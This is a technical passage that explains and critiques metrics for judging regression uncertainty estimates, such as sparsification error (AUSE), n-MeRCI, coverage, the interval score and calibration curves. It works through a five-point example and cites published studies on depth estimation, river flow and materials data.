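AUSE also depends on the size of the units being ranked. In *Training-Free Uncertainty Estimation for Dense Regression*, Mi, Wang and colleagues (2019) tested a network that sharpens low-resolution images. They estimated uncertainty by measuring how much the output changed when they rotated and flipped the input. For the same network, AUSE was 0.121 when they ranked single pixels, 0.022 for square patches and 0.006 for whole images. Averaging over many pixels removes much of the random variation in the errors. It also makes the errors of different units more similar, so a bad ranking raises AUSE less.

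### Comparing with a random order

AUSE has a lower limit of 0 but, as Kristoffersson Lind and colleagues note, no clear upper limit, so a value such as 0.45 means little on its own. In the example, 0.45 is the score of a random order. To make comparison with a random order routine, Poggi and colleagues added a second score, the area under the random gain (AURG), which is the area between the flat random line and the model's curve. Higher is better, and a negative value means that removing the most uncertain points leaves worse predictions than removing points at random. Divided by the MAE as before, AURG is −0.39 for method A and 0.15 for method B.

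For a given set of errors, AUSE and AURG always add up to the area between the random line and the oracle, which is 0.45 in the example. The two scores therefore contain the same information when several methods supply uncertainties for one network's predictions. AURG as a share of this total is often easier to interpret than either score. In the example, Method B achieves a third of the improvement that a perfect order would bring.

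The study by Poggi and colleagues shows why the random line is worth drawing. When they trained on single-camera video and scored with RMSE, ensembles of networks trained on random subsets of the data had an AURG of −0.74, worse than a random ranking. When they trained with pairs of images from two cameras, the same method scored 0.96. They attribute the failure to the unknown scale of distances in single-camera video. Dropout's AURG instead fell from 0.94 with video to −2.17 with image pairs. The best method with image pairs, an ensemble whose members also predicted their own uncertainty, had an AURG of 2.46 and an AUSE of 0.81, so it achieved about 75% of the possible improvement over random.

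*Revisiting Gradient-based Uncertainty for Monocular Depth Estimation* (2025) also reports negative values for dropout and ensembles on the same kind of task. The AUSE column alone shows that these methods came last, but not that a user would be better off ignoring them.

### Risk–coverage and error-retention curves

Researchers who study when a model should decline to answer draw the same curve from right to left and call it a risk–coverage curve. Risk is the average error of the predictions kept, and coverage is the share kept. (This is different from the coverage of prediction intervals, which is the share of observed values that fall inside them.) An engineer who knows what average error is tolerable can read from the curve what share of predictions to keep.

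*Neuromorphic Monocular Depth Estimation with Uncertainty Modeling* (Bergkvist, Rydell and colleagues, 2026) evaluates networks that estimate distances from an event camera, a sensor whose pixels report changes in brightness instead of full frames. The network variants had normalized AUSE values between 0.18 and 0.30. For the best variant, keeping only the 10% of pixels with the lowest uncertainty reduced the RMSE from 0.59 to 0.12 metres. That point on the curve is more useful to a drone pilot than the area.

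The curves of some variants rose sharply at the end, where almost all pixels had been removed. The remaining pixels have the lowest predicted uncertainty, so the spikes must come from large errors among the most confident predictions, which is method A's problem on a larger scale. Bergkvist and colleagues instead take the spikes as a sign of poor ranking among highly uncertain predictions.

An error-retention curve reduces the influence of those last points. In one common form, the evaluator counts each removed point as an error of 0, as if an expert had supplied the right answer, and always divides by the full number of points. In the example, again subtracting the oracle and dividing by the MAE gives 0.30 for method A, 0.10 for method B and 0.20 for a random order. The methods keep their order, but the last remaining point now supplies 30% of A's total instead of more than half. This version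 suits a system that passes doubtful cases to a person, while the ordinary curve suits one that discards them.

### How many test points AUSE needs

Kristoffersson Lind and colleagues tested how four scores depend on the size of the test set. AUSE stabilized once the set had more than about 1,000 points, and only a calibration error stabilized with fewer. Averaged over many small test sets, AUSE showed no meaningful bias when each set had more than 64 points.

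AUSE still varies by chance from one test set to another. Suppose that all errors come from one normal distribution and σ is the same everywhere, so that any order is as good as random. The expected AUSE, calculated from the formula, is then about 0.57. Its standard deviation across test sets is about 0.76/√N for N test points, which is 0.08 for 100 points and 0.024 for 1,000.

The published values fit this well. Two of the artificial data sets have constant noise in the test data, and the true distributions scored 0.592 and 0.545 on them, with 1,000 points each. On the first, the energy-based model scored 0.571, which looks better than the true distribution's score, but chance could easily produce a difference of 0.02.

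Neighbouring pixels tend to have similar errors, so an image with 400,000 pixels provides far fewer than 400,000 independent tests.

### The objection to the oracle

Pernot argues that the oracle is the wrong target if σ is supposed to be a standard deviation. One of his reasons is that the oracle depends only on the errors, so an evaluator cannot tell from the distance to it whether the uncertainties have the right size.

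His other reason is that errors are random draws, so even correct uncertainties do not rank them perfectly. This also keeps Spearman's coefficient below 1. The curve would match the oracle only if the size of the errors always rose with σ, as it would if every error were exactly +σ or −σ.

For this reason, the true distribution scored 0.59 with constant noise and 0.23 with varying noise, rather than 0, on the artificial data of Kristoffersson Lind and colleagues. An AUSE of 0.3 could thus be excellent on one data set and mediocre on another. A poor prediction can even score much better than the true distribution, which a later section covers.

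An uncertainty estimate can rank errors well but understate their size. Gallant and Wilson (2026), in *Ranked Right, Sized Wrong*, trained ten networks to predict daily river flow in 269 basins in western Canada and used the networks' disagreement as σ. Over the full test period, the AUSE was 0.071, so the sparsification curve was close to the oracle's. But the errors' spread was about twice what σ implied at ordinary flows, and 18 times what it implied on the 603 basin-days when the river rose above its highest level in the training period.

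Part of that last figure comes from selecting days by observed flow, which favours days when the prediction was too low. When Gallant and Wilson grouped days by predicted flow instead, the factor still rose from 2.1 to 4.3. These uncertainties would badly mislead someone planning flood defences, and the problem does not show up in AUSE.

Some researchers add scores that depend on the size of the uncertainty. *MonoProb* (2023), a method for estimating depth from single images, points out that AUSE and AURG only assess uncertainty relative to other pixels in the same image. It introduces two measures of how well the uncertainty predicts the depth error. Pernot instead keeps the sparsification curve and changes the reference it is compared with.

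### A probabilistic reference

Pernot's replacement is the curve that would result if the predicted uncertainties were correct. The procedure resembles the simulated reference values for Spearman's coefficient:

1. For each test point, draw an artificial error from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation σ.
2. Remove the points in order of σ, as before, and compute the RMSE of the artificial errors that remain at each step.
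3. Repeat both steps several hundred times with new draws. Pernot used 500 repetitions.
4. Average the curves to get the reference, and at each step mark the range that contains the middle 95% of the simulated values.

If the curve of the observed errors stays inside this band, the errors are compatible with the uncertainties in both order and size. A curve below the band indicates that the uncertainties are too large, and a curve above it indicates that they are too small. The band widens towards the end, where few points remain.

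Methods A and B use the same five values of σ, so they share one reference. At the last step, the remaining point has σ = 1 under both methods, and the band runs from 0.03 to 2.24. The observed errors, 10 for A and 4 for B, both fall outside the band, even though B had a fairly good AUSE. At the first step, with all five points present, the observed RMSE of 5.1 exceeds the value of about 3.3 that the uncertainties imply, but with so few points this gap could be due to chance.

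Pernot recommends RMSE for this comparison because it makes the reference nearly independent of the shape of the error distribution. The average squared error is σ² for any distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation σ, but the average absolute error depends on the shape. It is 0.80σ for a normal distribution, 0.87σ for a uniform one and 0.71σ for a Laplace distribution, which has a sharper peak and heavier tails. When Pernot tried several shapes on simulated data, the RMSE references overlapped while the MAE references separated. The band still depends on the shape, since heavy tails widen it.

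He also advises against dividing the curve by its starting value. The division removes the separation between the MAE references, but it also removes the information about the size of the errors. Doubling every error would leave the divided curve unchanged.

Pernot adds up the absolute distances between the observed curve and the reference at 100 steps, from 0% to 99% of points removed. He computes the same sum for curves simulated from the uncertainties and uses the 95th percentile of those sums as a limit. If the observed curve's sum exceeds this limit, the errors are inconsistent with the uncertainties.

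He applied the test to published results from Palmer and colleagues for the diffusion of impurity atoms through materials, with 2,040 data points. The predictions came from a random forest, with uncertainties given before and after recalibration. Before recalibration, the uncertainties were too large by a factor of about √2, and the distance was 9.5, above the limit of 1.1. Recalibration reduced the distance to 1.5, but the limit for the new uncertainties was 0.91, so they still failed. The recalibrated uncertainties fitted well in the half of the data with larger uncertainties but deviated in the other half.

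Pernot then tried a simpler correction, dividing all the original uncertainties by √2. The distance fell to 0.77, just under a limit of 0.83. Because the division doesn't change the order of the points, AUSE measured against the oracle stayed exactly the same and did not reflect this improvement. Pernot adds that such a simple correction would not have worked on his other data sets.

The curve can also reveal anomalies that are averaged out in coarser checks. For a Gaussian process that predicted the stability of perovskite oxides, a family of crystals, the curve dropped abruptly to zero near the end because some points had uncertainties around 0.01 but errors below 10⁻⁸. Palmer and colleagues had sorted the data into 15 bins by uncertainty and had not seen these points. They were also hidden in Pernot's check with 20 bins, but visible with 30.

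The distance works better as a pass/fail test than as a score. It adds up deviations above and below the reference, so a large value does not show whether the uncertainties have the wrong overall size or the wrong order. Pernot suggests checking the average size separately by dividing each error by its σ and confirming that the variance of the results is near 1. The limit shrinks as the test set grows, because the simulated curves vary less. With hundreds of thousands of points, even trivial flaws will push the distance over the limit, and the plot becomes more informative than the test result.

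### When the oracle is a fair target

Pernot would keep the oracle for scores that try to predict the size of each error, but not for uncertainties that describe the spread of possible errors. Yu and colleagues' side network produces a score of the first kind. Its output is a rescaled absolute error, not a standard deviation, so a reference that simulates errors from it would make no sense. Kristoffersson Lind and colleagues likewise suggest that AUSE may be better suited to networks trained to predict their own loss than to networks that predict a distribution.

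Even for these networks, the oracle is a limit they cannot realistically reach, because they cannot predict noise either. When a network is meant to predict only error size, its distance to the oracle measures how much of that size remains unpredicted, whether because of noise or because of the network. But the same distance penalizes a network meant to predict a standard deviation for random variation it could not have avoided.

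Often, several methods supply uncertainties for the same predictions, and the choice of reference then does not affect their ranking. *Modeling uncertainty for Gaussian Splatting* (2024) defines AUSE as the area under the model's curve minus the area under the oracle's. Because the predictions are the same, so are the errors and the oracle curve, and subtracting the oracle's area shifts every score by the same amount. The reference becomes important when the predictions differ, or when someone wants to know whether the best method is good enough.

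For that last question, a simple baseline ranking can be as useful as either reference. Gallant and Wilson also ranked their basin-days by predicted flow alone, assuming that high flows are harder to predict. This gave an AUSE only slightly worse than the ten-network ensemble's, so a single prediction was enough to reproduce most of the ensemble's seemingly near-perfect ranking of errors.

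## Rescaled intervals and percentile trimming: the n-MeRCI score

Ranking scores ignore how much larger one uncertainty is than another, while a calibration test fails any method whose uncertainties are all too small by the same factor. Moukari and colleagues proposed n-MeRCI, the normalized mean rescaled confidence interval, as a compromise. An evaluator multiplies every σ by the same factor, just large enough for the intervals to cover a chosen share of the observed errors, then measures the intervals' average width. A method whose uncertainties are all ten times too small therefore scores as well as one with the right scale. The score is poor when a method underestimates uncertainty at some points and overestimates it at others, because the factor needed to cover the errors widens every interval.

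### From ratios to a score

The calculation has four steps:

1. For each test point, divide the absolute error by σ. The ratio is the factor that would make σ equal to the error.
2. Sort the ratios and take their α-th percentile, λ. If α is 95, intervals of half-width λσ cover 95% of the errors.
3. Average λσ over all test points.
4. Compare this average with two references:

n-MeRCI = (mean of λσ − MAE) / (max_α − MAE)

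Here max_α is the α-th percentile of the absolute errors. The MAE is the result for an oracle whose σ equals the error at every point, since all its ratios are 1. A method that gives every point the same σ results in max_α, because its intervals must all be as wide as the α-th percentile of the errors. The oracle scores 0 and the constant-σ method scores 1. Lower is better, and Moukari and colleagues describe a predictor that scores above 1 as useless.

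For the five test points, the ratios are:

| Test point | Absolute error | Ratio, method A | Ratio, method B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| 2 | 2 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| 3 | 3 | 0.75 | 1.50 |
| 4 | 4 | 0.80 | 4.00 |
| 5 | 10 | 10.00 | 2.00 |

Without trimming (α = 100), λ is the largest ratio, 10 for method A and 4 for method B. The average σ is 3 for both, so the average half-widths are 30 and 12. The MAE is 4 and the largest error is 10, which gives scores of 26/6 = 4.33 for A and 8/6 = 1.33 for B. Both methods do worse than a constant half-width of 10, which would cover all five errors.

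The score does contain information that rankings lack. Uncertainties of 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 rank these errors perfectly, as do 1, 10, 100, 1,000 and 10,000, so both sets have a Spearman coefficient of 1 and an AUSE of 0. But their n-MeRCI scores are 0.33 and about 370.

### The toy and depth experiments

Moukari and colleagues first tried the score on a toy problem with 20 training points from the curve y = x³, plus noise of standard deviation 3. To imitate faulty data, they added a large bias to the three points between x = −2.3 and x = −1.3 (15% of the data). They trained networks with one hidden layer of 100 units and compared four sources of σ. Three were existing techniques: dropout, networks trained from different random starts, and bagging, in which each network is trained on a different subset of the data. The fourth, which they call multi-epochs, requires no extra training because it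 saves copies of a single network at several stages late in its training and uses the disagreement between them.

They set α to 85, the percentage of sound points. Bagging scored 0.22, multi-epochs 0.48 and dropout 0.9. They had expected bagging to do best, and multi-epochs to be among the worst because a network that has settled on a solution should change little from one stage to the next. They took the results as confirmation but described the scores as very noisy because there were few points.

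The larger experiment used NYU Depth v2, a collection of indoor photographs with a measured distance for each pixel. Moukari and colleagues set α to 95 because they knew the measured distances were imperfect. They computed the score separately for each 0.1-metre band of distance and averaged the results. This makes the test harder, since a method gets no credit for merely assigning larger uncertainties to more distant pixels.

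They compared six methods. Multi-epochs, which they had expected to do badly on the toy problem, now had the best score, 0.11. The worst score, 0.65, came from a second network that learned to predict the first one's errors. Prediction accuracy varied much less. The MAE ranged from 0.29 for multi-epochs to 0.34 for the learned-error method, which did worst because it does not average several predictions.

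Moukari and colleagues argue that multi-epochs succeeds because large networks keep oscillating around a solution late in training and change most where their errors are still high. This is plausible, and a depth-estimation network may well behave differently from one with 100 units. But the explanation came after the result, and a poor score for multi-epochs would have fitted the earlier reasoning just as well. Neither experiment independently measured which uncertainties were best. The experiments show that n-MeRCI can separate methods with similar accuracy, but they are weak evidence that it ranks them correctly.

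### How trimming reverses the verdict on A and B

Percentile trimming ignores a fixed share of the most extreme test points. With α = 80, λ is the fourth smallest of the five ratios. (Many programs interpolate between neighbouring values instead, which matters for five points but not for thousands.) For method A, λ falls from 10 to 0.8 and the average half-width from 30 to 2.4. For method B, λ falls from 4 to 2 and the average half-width from 12 to 6.

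The published formula is then undefined, because the trimmed maximum error and the MAE are both 4 and the denominator is 0. This can happen because the formula trims the ratios and the maximum error but not the MAE. If the fifth error were 100 instead of 10, the MAE would be 22, above the trimmed maximum of 4, and the denominator would be −18. Method B's ratio at that point would be 20 instead of 2, so its λ would be 4 and its average half-width 12, while method A's average half-width would stay at 2.4. Method A would then score 1.09 and method B 0.56. B would have the better score even though its intervals are five times as wide, because wider intervals score better when the denominator is negative. A single outlier can therefore reverse the ranking, although Moukari and colleagues designed the score to be robust to outliers.

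The natural fix is to trim the MAE as well. Moukari and colleagues probably did this in the depth experiment, where they removed the worst 5% of the points and reported the MAE for the remaining 95%. In the example, the trimmed MAE at α = 80 is 2.5. The next table shows the results of the corrected formula at four levels of trimming.

| α | Half-width, constant | Average half-width, A | Average half-width, B | Score, A | Score, B |
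|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 60 | 3 | 2.25 | 4.5 | 0.25 | 2.50 |
| 80 | 4 | 2.4 | 6 | −0.07 | 2.33 |
| 100 | 10 | 30 | 12 | 4.33 | 1.33 |

Ignoring one point in five reverses which method scores better. Method A, which assigns its smallest uncertainty to the worst prediction, improves from 4.33 to −0.07, below the oracle's score. Method B, which flags the worst prediction as uncertain, gets a worse score than before.

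Part of the reason is that trimming removes different points for different methods. The percentile of the ratios leaves out the point where the error is largest relative to σ. This is point 5 for method A (error 10, uncertainty 1) and point 4 for method B (error 4, uncertainty 1). Only B's intervals must therefore cover the error of 10, which both references, the trimmed MAE and the trimmed maximum, leave out.

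### What scores of 0, 1 and 0.5 mean

Moukari and colleagues present 0 as the lowest possible score, but this holds only without trimming, when λσ is at least as large as the error at every point and its average therefore cannot be smaller than the MAE. With trimming, some errors can stay outside their intervals without penalty. The best strategy is then to match the ordinary errors exactly and assign almost no uncertainty to the worst ones, which lowers the average λσ. If the errors follow a normal distribution with constant spread and α is 95, this strategy scores about −0.10 with the published formula and −0.03 with the trimmed MAE. No real method could do this, since it requires knowing the errors in advance, but a trimmed score gives developers an incentive to move in that direction.

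A score of 1 does not show that a method is useless either. If the noise is homoscedastic, the true σ is constant and scores exactly 1. Navrátil, Elder and colleagues (2021), in *Uncertainty Characteristics Curves*, also compare prediction intervals with a constant band, but they interpret a tie differently, in that a method that gains nothing over the band is not necessarily faulty because the noise may be constant.

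In practice, estimates of σ fluctuate, which pushes the score above 1 on such data. Suppose that σ is the standard deviation of five networks' predictions, that these predictions are normally distributed with exactly the right spread, and that the errors are normal and independent of the scatter in the predictions. The ratios of error to σ then follow a Student's t-distribution with four degrees of freedom, whose 95% limits are ±2.78, compared with ±1.96 for a normal distribution. The expected score at α = 95 is about 1.56. With 20 predictions per point instead of five, it is 1.09. An evaluator comparing a five-network ensemble with 20 dropout passes could mistake this difference for a difference in quality.

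Correct uncertainties can also score above 1 when the noise varies. Suppose that σ is 1 for 96% of the inputs and 10 for the other 4%, with normal errors and α = 95. A constant half-width of 2.36 covers 95% of the errors, though it misses most of those on the noisy inputs. To reach the same coverage, the true σ must be multiplied by 1.96 for every input, including the noisy ones, which gives an average half-width of 2.67. The true σ therefore scores 1.24, although it identifies exactly the inputs that a user should worry about. Because of the trimming at 95%, an estimator can score better by missing rare large errors than by widening its intervals to cover them.

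When large uncertainties are common, the true σ scores better than the constant but still far from 0. If half the inputs have σ = 1 and the other half σ = 3, the true σ scores 0.70. With normal errors and α = 95, it cannot score below about 0.19 on a large test set, however the noise varies, because the 95th percentile of the errors cannot exceed about 6.8 times the average σ. The best method on the depth data scored 0.11. Its uncertainties may have tracked systematic errors, which are more predictable than random noise, or they may have suited the trimmed score better than the true σ would.

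Moukari and colleagues also say that a score of 0.5 means the uncertainties are, on average, twice as large as the oracle's. By the formula, a score of 0.5 means that the average half-width is midway between the MAE and the trimmed maximum. This midpoint is twice the MAE only if the trimmed maximum is three times the MAE. At α = 95, the ratio of trimmed maximum to MAE is almost exactly three for Laplace-distributed errors. For normal errors it is 2.46, so a score of 0.5 corresponds to intervals 1.73 times as wide as the oracle's. Converting a score to a relative width therefore requires the test set's own errors.

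### Why a few tiny uncertainties can set the scale

Dividing by σ makes the score very sensitive to uncertainties near zero. An error of 0.5 gives a ratio of 0.5 if σ is 1, but 500 if σ is 0.001. Without trimming, one such point sets λ for the whole test set and greatly inflates all the intervals. With α = 95, λ can stay moderate as long as fewer than 5% of the points have extreme ratios, but it rises sharply once there are more. Ensembles and dropout are prone to this problem because their members sometimes agree almost perfectly on a wrong prediction.

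Adding the same constant to every σ can then improve the score. Adding 1.67 to each of method B's uncertainties, which range from 1 to 5, lowers the largest ratio from 4 to 1.5 and the average half-width from 12 to 7, so the untrimmed score improves from 1.33 to 0.50. For method A, adding 10 to every σ lowers the score from 4.33 to 1.30, and larger constants bring it as close to 1 as we like. Spearman's coefficient and AUSE stay the same.

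Researchers in conformal prediction have long known this remedy. Conformal prediction uses errors on held-out data to build intervals with guaranteed coverage, and its "normalized" versions divide each error by an estimate of how hard the point is to predict. In *Copula-based conformal prediction for Multi-Target Regression* (2021), the divisor is the estimated difficulty plus a nonnegative constant β. The review *Conformal Prediction* (2020) describes β as regulating how strongly the difficulty estimate affects the intervals. A very large β makes all intervals nearly equal in width. *Conditional validity of heteroskedastic conformal regression* (2023) warns that a poorly tuned constant introduces a strong bias, especially where the predicted variance is small compared with the constant.

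It is reasonable to add a constant to an ensemble's uncertainties to account for noise in the observations and mistakes that all the networks share, since disagreement between the networks captures neither. The evaluator should set the constant on validation data before scoring. Choosing it to minimize n-MeRCI on the test set fits the uncertainties to the same errors that were supposed to test them.

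### Faulty labels and real failures

Trimming is justified if the extreme points are mistakes in the test data. A depth sensor may return a wrong distance for a shiny surface, or someone may misplace a decimal point when typing a measurement. The recorded error is then large even though the prediction may have been fine, and a good σ should not reflect that error. Without trimming, one such label can determine the score of every method.

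The case for trimming is even stronger when fitting a model. You and Liu (2026), in *Robustness Quantification of Tail-trimming Effects for Interval CVaR Based Nonlinear Regression*, study training that minimizes the average loss between two percentiles. They prove, for a broad class of regression models, that a small change in the data distribution leads to only a small change in the fitted model if and only if the training ignores the largest losses. This reasoning does not carry over directly to evaluation. A model can benefit from ignoring points it cannot fit, but an evaluator usually wants to know about large errors, because the uncertainty is supposed to warn of them.

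The two aims conflict in one of the depth images, a photograph of a bedroom where the errors were concentrated on the carpet, a bedside lamp, a pillow and a window. Moukari and colleagues call the window clearly the most important region because its errors were the highest. Only multi-epochs and dropout assigned it high uncertainty, and multi-epochs also flagged the carpet. The researchers say this is why n-MeRCI ranked those two methods first and second.

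Yet trimming at α = 95 can hide this kind of failure. If a method misses the window, its pixels there combine large errors with small uncertainties, so they have the highest ratios of error to uncertainty and are trimmed first. If these pixels make up less than 5% of the total, missing them does not worsen the method's score, and their small values of σ even reduce its average half-width. The good scores of the two methods that flagged the window must then come from other pixels, or the window must have covered more than 5% of the pixels.

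The errors alone don't show whether the network or the labels were wrong about the window. The NYU distances come from a Kinect, an infrared sensor that has trouble with glass and sunlight, so some of the labels there may well be wrong. A method that flags the window deserves no special credit in that case, but if the labels are right, a robot that misjudges the distance to a window needs the warning.

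Wang (2026), in *When Does Trimming Help Conformal Prediction?*, analyses a closely related problem, in which someone discards suspicious points before using the rest to set the width of conformal intervals. Discarding points does not purify the data, in Wang's account. It leaves a selected sample that in general matches neither the original mixture nor the sound data. If a share ε of the points is faulty, and the filter keeps a share p_c of the sound points and p_d of the faulty ones, the share of faulty points that remains is

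ε p_d / ((1 − ε) p_c + ε p_d)

If 5% of the points are faulty, a filter that keeps 95% of the sound points and 20% of the faulty ones reduces the faulty share to 1.1%. A filter that keeps both kinds at the same rate leaves the share at 5%, however many points it discards.

Wang adds the condition that a filter should not select among the sound points by how well the model predicted them, because this distorts the data even if nothing is wrong with them. Filters that look at the observed value often select this way. Percentile trimming in n-MeRCI is an extreme case, because it ignores points based on the same ratio that the score evaluates.

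A filter that uses only the inputs avoids the distortion, but Wang notes that it cannot directly detect faults that affect only the labels. To find those, an evaluator needs outside information, such as a sensor's error flags, a repeated measurement or a manual check of the largest errors. The evaluator can then remove the same points for every method and compute all the scores without further trimming. If no filter passes an independent check, Wang recommends a rule fixed in advance, such as no trimming, but warns that this does not guarantee correct coverage when the data are contaminated.

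### Choosing α and showing more than one value

Moukari and colleagues advise choosing α according to the expected number of outliers, as they did with 85 on the toy data. Setting α exactly equal to the share of sound points is risky. If 5% of the labels are faulty and have enormous errors, the percentile at α = 95 falls on the largest ratio among the sound points, so a single sound point still sets the scale. If 2% of the labels are faulty, α = 95 corresponds to the 96.9th percentile of the sound points, and for correct uncertainties with normal errors, λ rises only from 1.96 to 2.16. It is safer to set α some way below the estimated share of sound points, although this ignores more real errors.

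High percentiles are also less stable, because few points determine them. With 1,000 test points, correct uncertainties and normal errors, the random error of λ is about 3% at α = 95 and about 4% at α = 99. *Approximate posterior recalibration* (2026) compares two ways to find a scale factor for Bayesian uncertainties and notes that a factor chosen by coverage has the same weakness, especially at levels close to 0 or 1. The other method divides each error by its σ and uses the spread of these ratios, which depends on all the points. Its random error in the 1,000-point example is about 2%, but it gives one factor for all coverage levels, and a few extreme ratios can distort that factor.

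No choice of α avoids the problem in the table above, where A and B tie at 40, A scores better at 60 and 80, and B scores better at 100. In the toy experiment, the score also varied irregularly with α, generally improving as α rose but getting worse around 60. Moukari and colleagues attribute this to high uncertainties near the corrupted points, where many predictions were correct. If they left the MAE untrimmed, the denominator may also have contributed, because it reaches zero at α = 57.5 for normal errors and at a higher α when there are outliers.

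Navrátil and colleagues therefore plot the whole range by multiplying all the uncertainties by a factor k that grows from zero. Their uncertainty characteristics curve plots the average half-width of the intervals for each k against the miss rate, the share of observations outside the intervals. A second curve shows the same trade-off for a constant band around the same predictions. The miss rate on the first curve changes when k equals one of the ratios of error to σ from the n-MeRCI calculation, so an n-MeRCI score describes one point on that curve.

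The area under the curve estimates the average half-width over all these values of k. For a constant band, it equals the MAE. In the five-point example, the areas are 7.6 for method A, 5.1 for method B and 4 for the constant, making A 91% worse than the constant and B 26% worse. Because the area includes every point, A gets no credit for failing to detect the worst error, but a faulty label can dominate the result.

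Their experiments show that comparing methods at a single level can mislead. On hourly traffic volumes from a motorway, they compared each of three methods with a constant band. The two trained to predict their own errors or noise beat their bands at miss rates below 20%, while dropout stayed close to its band over most of the range. All three methods' curves crossed their bands' curves, and the overall gains were small, at 4.9%, 3.2% and −4.0%.

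The contrast was larger on a toy problem with a gap in the training data. Navrátil and colleagues fitted a Bayesian neural network, which has a probability distribution over its weights, by Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, a slow but accurate sampling method. Its intervals widened in the gap, as they should. They were only 6.1% better than a constant band over the full curve, but 72.7% better over miss rates from 0 to 50%. In the gap, when both methods missed 70% of the points, the network's intervals were wider than the constant band because the widening was not yet enough to reach the observations in the middle. At a miss rate of 20%, the widening helped and the network's intervals were narrower than the band.

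Navrátil and colleagues also include a near-perfect method whose σ is the observed error plus a tiny amount of noise. Its curve is a vertical line at a fixed positive width. Every other curve eventually falls to zero width as the miss rate rises, so even a poor method ends up with a smaller width than the near-perfect one, which is how the lower bound in n-MeRCI fails.

If a report has no room for the full curve, a table of average half-widths at three or four values of α, with a column for the constant, is enough to show a reversal like the one between A and B. Computing these widths doesn't require dividing by a number that might be close to zero. If a particular level matters, such as the 99% required by a safety rule, the table should include it.

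### Conformal prediction and the fate of the score

The core of n-MeRCI, apart from its awkward normalization, is close to a widely used procedure. *Scaling-Score Conformal Prediction for Multi-Target Regression* (2026) describes the standard method for building conformal intervals. Each of n held-out points gets a score, which in the normalized version is the error divided by a local estimate of scale. For intervals that should cover 80% of new observations, the method uses the score with rank 0.8(n + 1), rounded up. This score is almost the same as λ. *Regression Conformal Prediction with Nearest Neighbours* (2014) explains that the error is divided by scale because an error is more surprising at a point where the model should have been accurate.

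The small difference in rank matters for small samples. With five points, 0.8 × 6 is 4.8, which rounds up to 5, so conformal prediction would use the largest ratio, 10 for method A and 4 for method B, and would not trim the error of 10. Five points are too few to guarantee 80% coverage on new data while ignoring one of them.

A more important difference is that n-MeRCI computes λ from the same test errors that the score evaluates, so the rescaled intervals cover the chosen share by construction. The score therefore cannot show whether a factor chosen in advance would still work on new data. *How Reliable is Your Regression Model's Uncertainty Under Real-World Distribution Shifts?* (2023) instead calibrates 90% intervals on validation data and then counts how many test observations they contain. This can reveal that a method's scale was right for the validation data but not for the test data,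 which n-MeRCI would hide by fitting a new λ.

The two references in n-MeRCI also depend on the errors of the network under test. That is harmless if several methods supply uncertainties for the same predictions. If the predictions differ, each method has its own scale, and a network with larger errors can get a better score than one with narrower intervals. In an example from Navrátil and colleagues, two models were fitted to the same data and the intervals were rescaled to miss 5% of the observations. The constant band had a full width of 2.2 around one model's predictions and 1.7 around the other's. *Benchmarking uncertainty quantification for engineering regression under graded distribution shift* (2026) instead divides interval widths by the range of the target values in the full dataset, which is the same for every model. These widths are comparable between models, but they mix the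 quality of the uncertainties with the accuracy of the predictions, which Moukari and colleagues wanted to separate.

n-MeRCI seems to have found few users. Kristoffersson Lind and colleagues did not include it among the four scores that they compared in 2024. Xiang, Barnes and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring and Modeling Uncertainty Degree for Monocular Depth Estimation*, work on the same task as the NYU experiment and review the available measures without listing it. They too wanted a score that does not reward accurate predictions, but they chose Spearman's coefficient, which ignores the relative sizes that n-MeRCI was meant to capture.

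## Coverage, width and calibration: testing the size of uncertainties

Multiplying every σ by ten doesn't change Spearman's coefficient, AUSE or n-MeRCI, so none of them can detect uncertainties that are all far too small, like those in the river-flow study. Tests of size compare the model's σ directly with the errors, without rescaling it.

### Counting hits and charging for width

The simplest test turns each prediction into an interval and counts how many observed values fall inside. If the interval for test point i runs from lᵢ to uᵢ and there are N test points, then

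coverage = (number of points with lᵢ ≤ yᵢ ≤ uᵢ) / N

mean width = (1/N) Σ (uᵢ − lᵢ)

Evaluators compare the coverage with the nominal level, which is the share of observed values the intervals are supposed to contain. If errors are normally distributed, intervals of ±σ should contain 68% of the observed values and intervals of ±1.96σ should contain 95%. Coverage below the nominal level means the uncertainties are too small. Evaluators also have to report the width, because very wide intervals can reach 100% coverage.

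Method A's ±σ intervals contain the first four of the five observed values, so its coverage is 80%. Method B's contain only the first two, so its coverage is 40%. The mean width is 6 for both. Coverage therefore favours A, even though A gives its smallest uncertainty to the worst prediction. That prediction counts as one miss, although the observed value lies 9 units outside the interval. B misses three points, by 1, 3 and 5 units. If we multiply every σ by ten, both methods cover all five points, with a mean width of 60.

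The interval score, also known as the Winkler score, combines width with the distance of each miss. For an interval with nominal level 1 − α,

interval score = (u − l) + (2/α) · (distance from y to the interval, or 0 if y is inside)

Lower scores are better, and evaluators average the score over the test set. It is a proper scoring rule, so a forecaster who knows the true distribution gets the best expected score by reporting the interval that follows from it. At the 80% level, α is 0.2 and each unit of distance outside the interval adds 10 to the score. The misses total 9 units for both method A and method B, so both score 6 + 10 × 9/5 = 24. They tie at every nominal level, because only the penalty per unit changes. Both do worse here than a constant half-width of 4, which scores 20.

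Another combination is the coverage width-based criterion (CWC), which Khosravi and colleagues proposed in 2011. As Wibbeke, Rohjans and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating the Quality of the Quantified Uncertainty*, define it,

CWC = W if c ≥ λ, and W · (1 + e^(−η(c − λ))) if c < λ

W is the mean width divided by the range of the target values, c is the coverage, λ is the nominal level, and η, usually 50, sets the size of the penalty. Lower is again better. With λ = 80%, method A has no penalty. Method B's coverage is 40 percentage points too low, which multiplies its score by about e²⁰, or 485 million. The two methods tie on the interval score, but B's CWC is almost half a billion times A's.

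### Calibration curves and z-scores

Correct coverage at one level does not guarantee correct coverage at another. Kuleshov, Fenner and Ermon (2018), in *Accurate Uncertainties for Deep Learning Using Calibrated Regression*, therefore check many levels at once. They assume that the model outputs a full distribution for each input. For each level p, they count the share p̂ of observed values that fall below the value the model expects to exceed y with probability p. A calibration curve plots p̂ against p, and a calibrated model follows the diagonal. Their calibration error sums the squared gaps over a chosen list of levels:

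calibration error = Σ wⱼ (pⱼ − p̂ⱼ)²

They set all the weights wⱼ to 1. The same idea works with intervals centred on the prediction. If the errors are normal, the example gives:

| Nominal level | Half-width | Coverage, A | Coverage, B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.67σ | 40% | 40% |
| 80% | 1.28σ | 80% | 40% |
| 95% | 1.96σ | 80% | 60% |

The sum of the squared gaps is 0.03 for A and 0.29 for B, so the curve agrees with simple coverage.

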